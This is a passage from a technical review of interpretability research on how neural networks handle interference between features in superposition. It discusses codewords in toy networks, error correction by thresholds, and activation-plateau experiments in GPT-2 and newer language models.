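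The lower limit on interference for linear readouts helps to explain the difference. For 100 features and 50 neurons, the typical leak from an active feature into each other output is at least about a tenth of the signal. Suppose that one input has the value 1, that the network outputs g instead of 1, and that the leak into the other 99 outputs is perfectly even. The total errors are then:

- squared error: (1 − g)² + g², which is smallest at g = 0.5, where it is 0.5
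- fourth power: (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99, which is smallest at g = 0.82, where it is about 0.006

Ignoring half the inputs gives an average loss of 0.5 under either measure. Squared error therefore does not favor sharing neurons, while the fourth power strongly favors it because it penalizes many small errors far less than a few large ones.

The real advantage was smaller than this idealised calculation suggests, but still large. A baseline that ignores half the inputs had about 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding a constant offset to the outputs of the ignored inputs reduced this to about 26 times. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained networks with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 instead of 4, and all of these networks spread the error evenly over the 100 features.

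Borobia and colleagues, in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast in a much larger experiment. They trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks, varying the loss, width, number of features per neuron and input sparsity. They then compared the cross-talk of each network's best linear readouts with the theoretical minimum. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error had 1.0002 times the minimum cross-talk, while those trained on squared error had between 18.6 and 32.3 times the minimum. Such high ratios mean that some features barely affect the neurons, as would happen if these networks also ignored part of their inputs.

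The networks also differed in how many features could be active at once before some feature became unrecoverable by any linear readout with a cutoff. Under squared error this limit was 1, so at least one feature had no guarantee even when a single feature was active. With the fourth power of the error, the limit rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest, which had 400 neurons. Borobia and colleagues had predicted 10.8 for the widest networks before training them. These are worst-case limits, and the networks would tolerate more active features on typical inputs.

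Random directions also reach the minimum, so a ratio close to 1 does not show that training found a clever arrangement. The trained networks had a higher limit on active features than untrained ones, but the advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the width increased. Training on the fourth power seems to matter mainly because it makes the neurons represent every feature, not because it arranges the features especially well.

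The toy networks may also have less cross-talk than real language models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model find feature directions with more cross-talk than random directions have. When Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of the model, the cross-talk fell to within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers they compared. The excess therefore comes from something the language model learned that has no counterpart in the toy networks.

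### Codewords

The network trained on the fourth power was simple enough for Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim to figure out most of how it works. Its input weights fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features.

Researchers tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature by moving the activations that one feature produced to another feature's codeword neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. The identity of a feature therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on exactly how active each one is.

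The output weights nearly equal a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes closest to undoing them. Because the codewords overlap only a little, this means the network reads each feature from roughly the neurons that encode it.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network. They are the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the output weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from this description, both with the trained codewords and with designed ones:

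| Network | Loss compared with the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, evenly shared, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the inputs ignored | 28 |

The choice of codewords therefore matters little, as long as no two overlap too much and each neuron has a similar load. The remaining 13% comes from smaller adjustments to the weights. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights. This tendency accounts for about two thirds of the variation inside the codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not explain the rest.

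The result resembles the random sparse wiring that Hänni and colleagues proposed for logic gates, although this network computes continuous values. *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND* also reports two-valued weights in small networks trained on the universal AND.

### What the codewords do about noise

Three parts of this solution limit interference. One is the small negative weights. When a feature has the value 1, its codeword neurons receive about 0.34 and the other neurons receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the feature activates only its codeword neurons. The negative weights also create a very small threshold, so a second feature with less than about 6% of the first one's strength cannot activate any neuron outside the first one's codeword.

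The ReLU does not stop all interference. An input of −1 should produce an output of 0, and on its own it leaves its codeword neurons inactive. But if it shares a neuron with an active feature, it subtracts 0.34 there and weakens that feature's signal.

Redundancy also helps, because a collision at one neuron affects only part of a feature's signal. In the hand-built circuits, doubling the number of copies left the mean squared error unchanged, but it would cut the mean fourth power of the error to a quarter. Redundancy therefore helps more under the loss used to train this network than under squared error.

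Finally, the network shrinks its outputs. With a single positive input, the output is only about 0.81 times the correct value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to leakage, since shrinking the active feature's output also shrinks the errors in the many inactive ones. The idealised calculation for the fourth power gives 0.82, though the close agreement may be partly luck.

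Shrinkage reduces the loss without making the features any easier to distinguish. Scaling the outputs back up to the correct size would scale up the leaks too, so a later layer would gain nothing.

None of this is an error-correction layer. The network receives exact inputs, so it has no inherited noise to remove. If a single active input were too high by 0.1, the output would be too high by about 0.08, which is again 0.1 after rescaling. This is correct for the task, since any value between 0 and 1 is a valid input and there is no reason to round it.

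### A network that discards strength

In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a network on a task closer to boolean features. The input is a set of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength. The network must assign the same probability to every token in the set and zero to all others, so it has to preserve which tokens are present and discard their strengths.

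This network also learned codes, giving each token large input weights to its own random-looking set of hidden neurons, which Gibson calls its hash. When several tokens are present, their hashes overlap, and the total inputs to the neurons vary widely. The hidden layer brings these totals down to nearly the same level. In Gibson's hand-built version, each neuron subtracts any part of its total x above a fixed level b. The result, x − ReLU(x − b), is b for every total above b. The trained weights have the same pattern, with negative output weights wherever the input weights are positive.

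This step removes a form of interference, because a neuron shared by three tokens ends up at about the same level as a neuron that belongs to only one. The network then gives each token a score that depends on how much of that token's hash is active. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so even a moderate difference in score becomes a large ratio in probability.

The method closely resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by marking a few positions for each member. To test whether an item is in the set, the filter checks whether all of the item's positions are marked. It never misses a member, but it sometimes accepts a non-member whose positions were all marked for other items.

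The risk of false tokens falls quickly with width. Suppose five of 10,000 tokens are present and each token uses 5 of 100 neurons. The five present tokens together activate about 23 neurons, and about six absent tokens should have all five of their neurons among them. If each token uses 10 of 200 neurons, the fraction of active neurons is the same, but an absent token appears present only if all ten of its neurons are active. A false token should then appear on only about 0.35% of inputs.

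Gibson observed such failures in the trained network. On rare inputs, a token that was not in the set received about the same probability as the tokens that were. Tokens with all but one of their neurons active received much less. The other probabilities stayed nearly equal, so one false token had little effect on the rest of the output. In a deeper network, however, the next layer would receive the false token as a full-strength feature.

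Gibson's explanation is incomplete, and in particular does not account for how evenly the network divides probability among the correct tokens. The example still shows that training can produce a nonlinear step that makes different totals nearly equal, at least when the task requires the network to ignore their size.

### Training on noise removal itself

Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the researchers behind the error-correction layer, has trained networks directly on its task. In the January 2026 essay *A tale of three theories*, the input is a list of boolean features, two or three of which are on, with a little random noise added to every value. The network has to return the list without the noise, using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features. The main example has 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons.

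Squared error also caused a problem here, because nearly all the correct outputs are zero. A network can achieve a low loss by always returning zero, which removes the features along with the noise. Vaintrob rebalanced the loss to discourage this.

He also replaced the ReLU with tanh(x)³, a function that is flat around zero and levels off for large positive and negative totals. After training, the input weights formed a large cluster around 0 and smaller ones around 1.5 and −1.5. All the large weights in a row of the input matrix, which has one row per neuron, had the same sign. For a neuron with positive weights, the function has these effects:

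| Case | Total at the neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No active feature, no noise | 0 | 0 |
| No active feature, noise of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| One active feature, noise of −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| One active feature, no noise | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| One active feature, noise of 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Two active features, no noise | 3 | 0.99 |

A neuron with no active feature removes over 90% of an error of 0.3, and a neuron with one active feature reduces the error to between a third and just over half its size. Two active features at the same neuron produce an output only a third higher than one does. The hidden layer does suppress noise with this choice of function and weights, but Vaintrob chose the flat parts of the function himself, and training found only the weights that use them.

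The connections from features to neurons looked random. Vaintrob compares this to frustration in physics, where a system has conflicting constraints that no orderly arrangement can satisfy all at once. Ideally, every feature would be perpendicular to every other, but there are too many features for the number of neurons. A random arrangement is then about as good as any other. When Vaintrob trained a network with more neurons than features, the irregularity disappeared and the weights took only five values.

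This agrees with the finding that designed codewords work about as well as trained ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) goes further by using an untrained toy model. The model uses Vaintrob's architecture, but draws its input weights at random from 0, 1 and −1 and reuses them for the output.

Vaintrob also tried a more standard setup, with a softmax loss and the GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The weights again formed clusters, but the clusters were less regular, and weights in different clusters were correlated. He expects ordinary networks to show the same main behaviour, although the theory is harder to apply to them.

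### Solutions without superposition

Training does not always lead to shared neurons. *Computation in superposition*, a post about memorising names, describes a network with six neurons that had to recognise eight famous athletes from their first and last names. The researchers expected it to add up votes from shared neurons, as their hand-built solution does. In that solution, each neuron responds to the names of four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. A wrong combination such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two, so a cutoff of 2.5 rejects it.

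The trained network used this method only in part. Some of its neurons worked in pairs that gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. For example, if Babe has a score of 1, Ruth −1 and Peyton 2, the total is 0 for Babe Ruth and 1 for Peyton Ruth. The two neurons, ReLU(total) and ReLU(−total), can then detect any total other than zero. This works for any number of athletes if no two share a first or last name.

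The trick doesn't require superposition, but it is sensitive to noise. A wrong combination can differ from zero by as little as 1, whether the scores run from 1 to 8 or from 1 to 1,000, so an error of a fixed percentage in the scores does more damage as the list grows. Even in the small trained network, randomly changing the weights by about 10% reduced accuracy.

The method also discards the person's identity, showing only that a pair of names is correct. The researchers suggest that a network that needs the identity for a later step may have to use the voting method instead. A task with only one layer may therefore give a misleading picture of what deeper networks learn.

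### Deeper networks

As of October 2026, no published example seems to exist of a deep network that learned an error-correction layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes a toy model whose representations extend across layers, but the model's purpose was to test the decomposition method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises with several layers, and whether anything like an error-correction layer would appear. Vaintrob names networks with more than two layers as a next step. These networks would have to compute boolean functions as well as remove noise.

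Such an experiment would need boolean features and a task that depends on a long chain of intermediate results. The one-layer results suggest that the loss should also penalise large errors heavily, because under squared error the network may ignore some features.

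## How would error correction produce activation plateaus?

Researchers cannot directly check whether a language model removes interference, because nobody has a complete list of its features. They can instead add a small vector to the activations, which a layer that removes interference should also remove. Hänni and colleagues point out that a network with error correction should therefore respond nonlinearly to such perturbations. Its output should hardly change until the perturbation passes a certain size, and then change quickly. The flat region is an activation plateau, and the narrow zone where the output changes quickly is the plateau boundary.

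### From a threshold to a plateau

Let the perturbation be a vector v of length t. The readout of feature k then changes by r_k · v, on top of the error e_k that interference has already caused. A correction step with threshold θ removes both errors together as long as

|e_k + r_k · v| < θ for every feature k.

Suppose feature 17 is off but reads 0.14 because of interference, and the step is the staircase with θ = 1/3. If the perturbation adds 0.1, the reading is 0.24 and the step still returns 0. If it adds 0.3, the reading is 0.44 and the step returns 0.32. If it adds 0.6, the reading is 0.74 and the step returns 1. Nearly all the change happens while the added amount rises from 0.19 to 0.53. Beyond that, the output stays flat on a new plateau, where feature 17 has switched from off to on.

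On the first plateau, the correction step outputs exactly what it would without the perturbation. Every later layer therefore receives the same input and adds the same new interference in both runs, so this interference cancels when a researcher compares them. Leftover interference can make the network's results slightly wrong without making its plateaus less flat.

Each feature's condition keeps the activations between two parallel walls perpendicular to the feature's readout vector. The plateau is the region inside all m pairs of walls, and a perturbation leaves it through the first wall it reaches. The final output may stay flat slightly beyond that wall, because flipping a feature doesn't always change the output. For example, if the network only uses feature 17 in an AND with a feature that is off, flipping feature 17 has no effect.

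A correction layer replaces the old activations in the networks that Hänni and colleagues constructed, but each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. This complicates the argument for transformers, because the perturbation stays in the stream unless a layer subtracts it. Even if the perturbation doesn't change any later layer's output, late activations will still differ slightly from those of the unperturbed run.

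### Why depth should sharpen the boundary

Any function that shrinks errors near 0 and 1 has to be steep somewhere in between, as the staircase is. Repeating the correction shrinks the errors further and makes the steep part steeper. With the staircase, readings up to 0.33 return to 0 after one correction, up to 0.44 after two, and up to 0.48 after three. Each additional correction narrows the steep zone around 0.5 to a third of its previous width.

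The steps in a trained network are probably softer, since perfect noise removal is impossible when features share too few neurons, as *A tale of three theories* notes. The majority-vote formula for faulty gates, 3x² − 2x³, is a convenient example of a soft step:

| Reading | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
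| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A single soft step barely produces a plateau. After four steps, the output is flat for readings up to about 0.3, and the difference between readings of 0.4 and 0.6 has grown from 0.2 to 0.8. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one step and about 58 after ten. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same process as points being pulled towards the two ends, so few remain near the boundary.

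Depth can also sharpen the boundary because one flipped feature may flip others in later layers, as happened in the hand-built rotation network.

### Two predictions about real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, derived two predictions from error correction:

1. Real activations, which the model produces from actual text, should lie on plateaus.
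2. A perturbation towards a feature should leave the plateau at a shorter length than a perturbation in a random direction.

The proposed explanation starts from an estimate that about 100 of some 20,000 features are on at a time. A random perturbation changes many readings slightly, and error correction removes all these changes. A perturbation of the same length towards a few features changes a few readings by larger amounts, so one of them should reach the threshold sooner.

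Heimersheim and Mendel didn't know the model's features, so they used the difference between two real activations instead. They expected this difference to involve a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign, since moving towards the second activation also weakens the features of the first. Their explanation considers only the features that switch on. For boolean features, switching off should matter just as much, because the staircase changes its output whether a reading rises above 1/3 or falls below 2/3. Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, 2024) also note the negative features, but expect them to be less meaningful to the model.

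To test the first prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel compared real activations with random vectors as starting points. The threshold argument gives only indirect support for a difference between the two. If feature directions are random, a random vector as long as a real activation changes the readings of absent features by about √(s/d), which is also the size of the interference in the real activation. If the thresholds can remove errors of that size, the random vector also lies on a plateau, the one where every feature is off.

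The contrast therefore needs a further assumption. Training might arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less than random directions would. Common features could also produce the contrast. If a feature is on in half of all texts, a random vector drawn with the same mean and variance gives it a reading between 1/3 and 2/3 about a quarter of the time. Such a reading is on the steep part of the staircase, where even a small perturbation has an effect.

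### A worked example of the second prediction

How much sooner a perturbation leaves the plateau depends on how many features it involves. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) gives the same explanation for sensitive directions and raises the question of how the response should scale with the number of features. The following calculation, which is not from any of these works, answers this for an idealised case.

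Suppose m = 20,000 features have random directions of length 1 in d = 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. Each feature is read out along its own direction, the threshold is 1/3, and all readings are exact before the perturbation.

- A perturbation of length t along one feature direction changes that feature's reading by t, so it reaches the threshold at a length of 0.33.
- A random perturbation changes each reading by about t/√768, or 0.036t. By the usual estimate, √(2 ln m), the largest of the 20,000 changes is about 4.4 times as big, so the first reading reaches the threshold at a length of about 2.1. The estimate is slightly too high, and 2.2 or 2.3 is more typical.
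- A perturbation spread evenly over k features changes each of their readings by t/√k, so it reaches the threshold at a length of √k/3.

| Direction | Length at which the threshold is reached |
|---|---|
| One feature | 0.33 |
| 10 features | 1.05 |
| 39 features | 2.1 |
| Random | 2.1 |
| 100 features | 3.3 |

By this calculation, a perturbation towards features leaves the plateau sooner than a random one only if it involves fewer than d/(2 ln m) features, or about 39 here. This number doesn't depend on the threshold θ, which cancels out.

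The figures for several features leave out their accidental overlaps, which make some readings change by more than t/√k. With 100 features, the first reading should reach the threshold at a length of about 1.8. That is still slightly sooner than for a random direction, but the factor has shrunk from more than six to about 1.3.

The second prediction therefore does not automatically hold for the difference between two real activations. If the difference involves 200 equally strong features, their direct effect reaches the threshold only at a length of 4.7. However, features may differ in strength, and a single feature is enough to make the direction sensitive if it accounts for more than 1/39 of the squared length of the difference.

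### Interference uses up part of the plateau

The example assumed exact readings, but interference from the features already on reduces the size of the perturbation that can be tolerated. With s features on, the typical error of a reading is √(s/d). A random perturbation of length t raises it to √((s + t²)/d), as if another t² features were on. For all 20,000 readings to stay within 1/3, s + t² has to be below about 5. The plateau therefore extends to a length of about 1.4 in a random direction when three features are on, and has almost disappeared when five are on.

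With 100 features on, the typical error is 0.36 before any perturbation. Many readings are already past the threshold, so the activation does not lie on a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel's estimate of 100 active features therefore does not fit this simple model. If GPT-2 has plateaus and error correction causes them, its features must differ from 100 equally strong ones in random directions. Most might be weak, or features that occur together might interfere unusually little. The sparse-autoencoder features that Borobia and colleagues examined had more cross-talk on average than random directions, but that average includes pairs of features that never occur together.

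The second prediction is much safer when few enough features are on for the model to work. If each activation has at most four features on, the difference between two activations involves at most eight features, far fewer than 39.

### Mixtures of features

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* turns the second prediction into a more precise one about mixtures. It models the network's response to a perturbation v as

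R(v) = F( Σ w_k |φ_k · v|^p ),

where w_k is the sensitivity to feature k and F is any function of the total. The exponent p determines how much it matters whether the perturbation concentrates on one feature.

With p = 2, concentration doesn't matter. If the network is equally sensitive to two perpendicular features, an even mixture of them leaves the plateau at the same length as either one alone. A linear network behaves this way because its output changes by Jv for some matrix J, and the squared size of that change has the form above with p = 2. Such a response cannot favor all the features over other directions. If it is equally strong in all directions, it favors none of them, and if it is stronger in some, then some mixtures of the features it responds to most have more effect than the feature it responds to least.

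As p grows, the largest single change increasingly determines the response. In the limit, each feature has an independent threshold, as in the worked example. To cross a threshold, an even mixture of two features then has to be √2 times as long as a single-feature perturbation, or 0.47 instead of 0.33. With p = 3, it has to be only 1.12 times as long. Error correction that favors features over other directions requires p > 2.

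The paper checked this on the untrained toy model of noise removal, where the features are known. In an example with 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons, perturbations along single features left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70 and random directions at 5.93. The order is as predicted, and fits to many pairs of features gave a p between 3 and 3.4. (The lengths are well above 1, the normal strength of a feature, because the test counted the plateau as broken only when the output change reached half its maximum.)

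The differences are much smaller than independent thresholds would produce. With independent thresholds, a random perturbation would have to be more than 20 times as long as one along a feature, rather than 1.4 times. Shared neurons explain part of the gap. Each neuron in the toy model takes input from about a tenth of the features, so a random perturbation of length t changes the total input to a typical neuron by about 0.32t, while a perturbation of the same length along one feature changes the total input to that feature's neurons by t. Many small changes can also add up, because the test measured the total change in the output.

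Hänni and colleagues' correction layer also applies its thresholds to shared neurons, so one threshold per feature is an idealisation. As a neuron combines more readings, random perturbations affect it more and feature directions stand out less from random ones.

### What else should hold

Plateaus alone are weak evidence of error correction. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan argued that any model that handles slightly different inputs correctly should have them, even without superposition. The threshold argument also implies several more specific predictions:

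- **Distance between layers.** The boundary should be sharper the more correction steps lie between the perturbation and the measurement. If there is only one soft step, there may be no visible plateau.
- **Crowding.** The width of a plateau should depend on the threshold and on m/d, the number of features per dimension. If d and s stay the same, doubling m should make plateaus in random directions about 29% narrower when features share neurons as in the correction layer, but only about 3% narrower when each has its own threshold. These figures leave out interference that is already present, which would narrow the plateaus further.
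- **Meaning.** Two inputs that differ in one feature should have the same kind of boundary between them whether that feature is important to a reader or trivial, provided the output depends on it.
- **Angle.** Many experiments rotate the activation vector and keep its length fixed. A rotation by an angle α in a random direction multiplies the readings of active features by about cos α. A reading of 1 falls to 2/3 at 48° and to 1/2 at 60°, so plateaus should end by about 48° after one staircase step and by 60° after many.
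- **The path between two activations.** On a straight path from one real activation to another, every feature that switches on rises from 0 to 1, and every feature that switches off falls from 1 to 0. If all are boolean and have the same threshold, they flip together near the midpoint and produce a single sharp boundary, however many there are. Different thresholds would spread the flips out and could turn the boundary into a gradual slope.
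- **New plateaus.** Adding a feature at its normal strength should move the activations onto another plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed testing this by adding and removing the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.
- **Continuous features.** There should be no plateau along the value of an active continuous feature, since a threshold cannot correct that value. If such a feature can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 should change the output, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 may have no effect.

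## What has been measured in language models?

Researchers first looked for activation plateaus in GPT-2, a family of small language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and by 2026 they had moved on to open models with up to nine billion parameters. The procedure has stayed much the same. They run a text through the model, run it again with the residual stream changed at an early layer, usually at the last token, and compare the results. The outcome depends heavily on the baseline, and a better baseline undermined one of the first findings.

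### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text. They changed the residual stream just before the second of the model's 12 layers and measured how much its next-token prediction changed. Their main measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

When they rotated a real activation in a random direction without changing its length, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. When they started from a random vector instead, it rose immediately. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and give a typical activation length of about 56, so a 40° rotation moves an activation by about 38. Two real activations are typically 40 to 50 apart. The plateau around an activation therefore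 extends in a random direction for almost the distance that typically separates it from another text's activation.

The contrast between real and random starting points means little unless the random vectors resemble activations. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. An isotropic vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction, has most of its length in directions where activations hardly vary and to which later layers may barely respond. Suppose that 10 of the 768 dimensions hold half of the variance. An isotropic perturbation has 1.3% of its squared length in those 10 dimensions, compared with half for a perturbation that has the same covariance as real activations. If later layers respond only to those dimensions, the second perturbation has about six times the effect of the first, even if the model has no thresholds or features.

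A random starting point also needs the right mean, because the activations at a layer have a nonzero mean. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore drew their random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. They found that isotropic directions had much less effect than the matched ones. The match is still imperfect, since real activations are probably more clustered than samples from a normal distribution.

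For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts flat even if the model corrects nothing. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the activations after the last layer, where no layers remained to correct them. They therefore preferred to measure the plain distance between the final activations with and without the perturbation. By that measure, the region around a real activation was a gentle slope with a sharp rise at its end, rather than a plateau.

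A plateau can slope somewhat even if the model corrects errors, because the residual stream carries the perturbation along, but the slope makes it harder to define where the plateau ends.

### Directions towards other activations

Heimersheim and Mendel's second test moved real activations either towards the activation of an unrelated text or towards a matched random vector. Moving towards the other text changed the output after a smaller movement. This difference disappeared when they perturbed the last layer instead of the second, so it comes from the layers in between and not from the step that turns activations into probabilities.

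In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he had become less confident in this result because of *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, his study with Daniel Lee. The direction from the original activation to a target is the target minus the original, so moving along it also removes part of the original. This can change the output a great deal whatever the target is. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this problem by moving along the difference between two other activations, which they call a mixture.

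One study perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. On average, directions that subtracted the original activation had a larger effect than mixtures. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of matched random vectors, so the advantage of real activations nearly disappeared.

The subtraction cannot be the whole explanation, because both directions in the first test contained it. The two tests also differ in where the path leads. A path towards another activation ends at an activation the model would produce for a different text, while a path along a mixture does not lead to the activation of any particular text. Heimersheim and Mendel may therefore have measured how soon the model switches from one text to another. In any case, the corrected result is only weak evidence against error correction, because in the threshold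 calculation for independent features, a direction made up of hundreds of equally strong features had little advantage over a random one.

Single SAE directions are a better test, if they are the model's features. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the directions of SAE features that were inactive in the text. Directions from all the autoencoders had more effect than isotropic ones, but some had more effect than matched mixtures and some had less. The effect was larger for autoencoders with a lower L0, the average number of features they use to rebuild an activation.

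Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions found directions no more influential than those from ordinary autoencoders, though their training might be expected to favor influential ones. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the directions from some of these autoencoders are closer to isotropic, which would weaken the directions' effect.

The matched baseline also largely resolved an older puzzle about SAE errors. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had changed the model's predictions far more than an isotropic perturbation of the same size did, which made the errors look "pathological". At layer 6, a matched mixture of that size changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction did, though the agreement was less consistent at other layers.

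### Activations assembled from SAE features

If an activation is a combination of a few features, then combining a different few should produce an activation with its own plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They built synthetic activations by taking the SAE features active in a real activation and replacing each with another that is active about equally often, at the same strength. A more careful version also reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the others. They then perturbed the input to layer 1 and measured the effect after layer 11.

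They first moved 1,000 real activations towards each of these types of synthetic activation. The table shows where along each path the output changed fastest. For the last column, they rescaled every path to run exactly from the starting activation to its target.

| Target | Perturbation length at the steepest point | Share of the path to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
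| Synthetic, frequencies and angles matched | 21.7 | 56% |
| Synthetic, frequencies matched | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random vector, mean and covariance matched | 26.2 | 65% |

When used as targets, the careful synthetic activations gave results close to those of real activations, although the directions toward all these targets subtract the original activation. But when synthetic activations were used as starting points, the area around real activations was the flattest. The area around the careful synthetic activations was no flatter than around matched random vectors, and the area around the simpler ones was less flat.

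Giglemiani and colleagues also passed real activations through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the reconstructions still had plateaus, so poor reconstruction does not explain this failure. The plateau therefore depends on which features occur together, at least for activations built from SAE features.

That is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which every short list of boolean features has its own plateau. There is evidence against one possible fix, which is to assume that features that often occur together interfere unusually little. The features active in a real activation had an average cosine similarity of about 0.29 to one another, compared with about zero for random directions. But this overlap may be an artifact if the autoencoder splits one of the model's features into several similar ones. A network could also use readouts that overlap less than the directions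 do.

The same work also found that a real activation had about 21 active SAE features, far fewer than the 100 that Heimersheim and Mendel had assumed, and that the strongest accounted for about half of the total strength. This result is more favorable to the theory because, by a rough calculation, these features produce about as much interference as one or two equally strong ones, few enough for the simple threshold model to have a plateau. But most of the other features had only a few percent of the strongest one's strength, so a common threshold would erase them along with the noise.

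### Which parts of the network produce plateaus

In October 2025, researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, to find out where plateaus arise. They took two texts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved the last token's early activation from one to the other in small steps. If x is the later activation at some step, and A and B are the later activations for the two texts, the relative distance is

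|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|),

which is 0 at the first text and 1 at the second.

For some pairs, the relative distance stayed near 0, rose steeply somewhere along the path and then stayed near 1. For others, it rose in a fairly straight line. Boolean features with similar thresholds should give the first shape. The second could come from continuous features or from thresholds at many different levels, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

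Where plateaus did occur, they built up gradually across layers. Measuring at a later layer or starting from an earlier one made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. The researchers then varied the starting layer while keeping the number of layers crossed fixed. Crossing more layers sharpened the boundary from every starting layer, and early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

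To separate the effects of attention, which moves information between tokens, from those of the MLPs, the researchers froze one at a time by replacing its output in every layer with the average over the whole path. The plateaus remained when attention was frozen but disappeared when the MLPs were frozen. This fits the theory, in which MLP-like layers correct errors, but many other explanations would predict the same result because freezing the MLPs removes much of the network's nonlinearity.

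Plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large that was trained with LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations before each block, and then fine-tuned to work without it. A network can therefore have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm might still have helped create them during training.

The MLPs' sensitivity peaked at the boundaries. The researchers measured sensitivity by the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes from each input to each output. These slopes roughly multiply from layer to layer, so small differences can build up. For example, if every layer stretched differences by 20% at the boundary and shrank them by 10% elsewhere, after 20 layers they would be about 38 times their original size at the boundary and about an eighth of it elsewhere. More neurons also switched between positive and negative output at the boundary than elsewhere on the path, even after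 correcting for step size.

The gradual build-up is more consistent with many soft correction steps than with one hard threshold. But the Jacobian measures sensitivity in all directions together, so these peaks don't show whether the MLPs restore individual features.

### Single concepts in newer models

Tests on newer models began in 2024, when *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues) reported regions of stable output in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The March 2026 post *Finding features in transformers* revisited the question of feature directions, using Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B.

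As well as using an autoencoder, the post built contrastive directions. For language, it subtracted the average activation on 30 English prompts from the average on their Mandarin equivalents. The other two directions led from male to female and from Python to Haskell. The experiments rotated the activations of ten new prompts towards the opposite class, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, and measured the distance at the second-to-last layer.

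Perturbations along contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than perturbations along differences between random activations. In most cases, SAE directions behaved like the random differences, whether the features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or picked at random. The gap between contrastive and other directions remained with vector addition instead of rotation, with KL divergence or cosine distance as the metric, and with perturbations to Gemma at layer 8 instead of layer 2.

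The response also matched the model's output. In a comment on the post, a co-author reported that Qwen produced about 80% Mandarin tokens after a rotation of about 20° from English towards Mandarin. The response curve also peaked at about that angle.

This is better evidence for sensitive directions than the 2024 test, but the comparison still favors contrastive directions. Rotating an English prompt's activation towards Mandarin moves it towards a likely activation for a different text, while rotating it along a random difference does not. It is also unclear whether "Mandarin instead of English" is a single feature. If it consists of many features, the threshold theory predicts that a perturbation along it should leave the plateau later than one along a single SAE feature. The perturbations along SAE features left later, so these features may be poor estimates of the model's features, or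 the theory may be wrong about sensitivity.

### Directions and their mixtures

A June 2026 paper by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoids the problem of the destination by starting from unrelated five-token web texts. It tests whether a perturbation that mixes two concepts has to be longer than one along either concept alone to leave the plateau. It reports the result as an exponent p, which is 2 if mixing makes no difference and higher if the mixture has to be longer.

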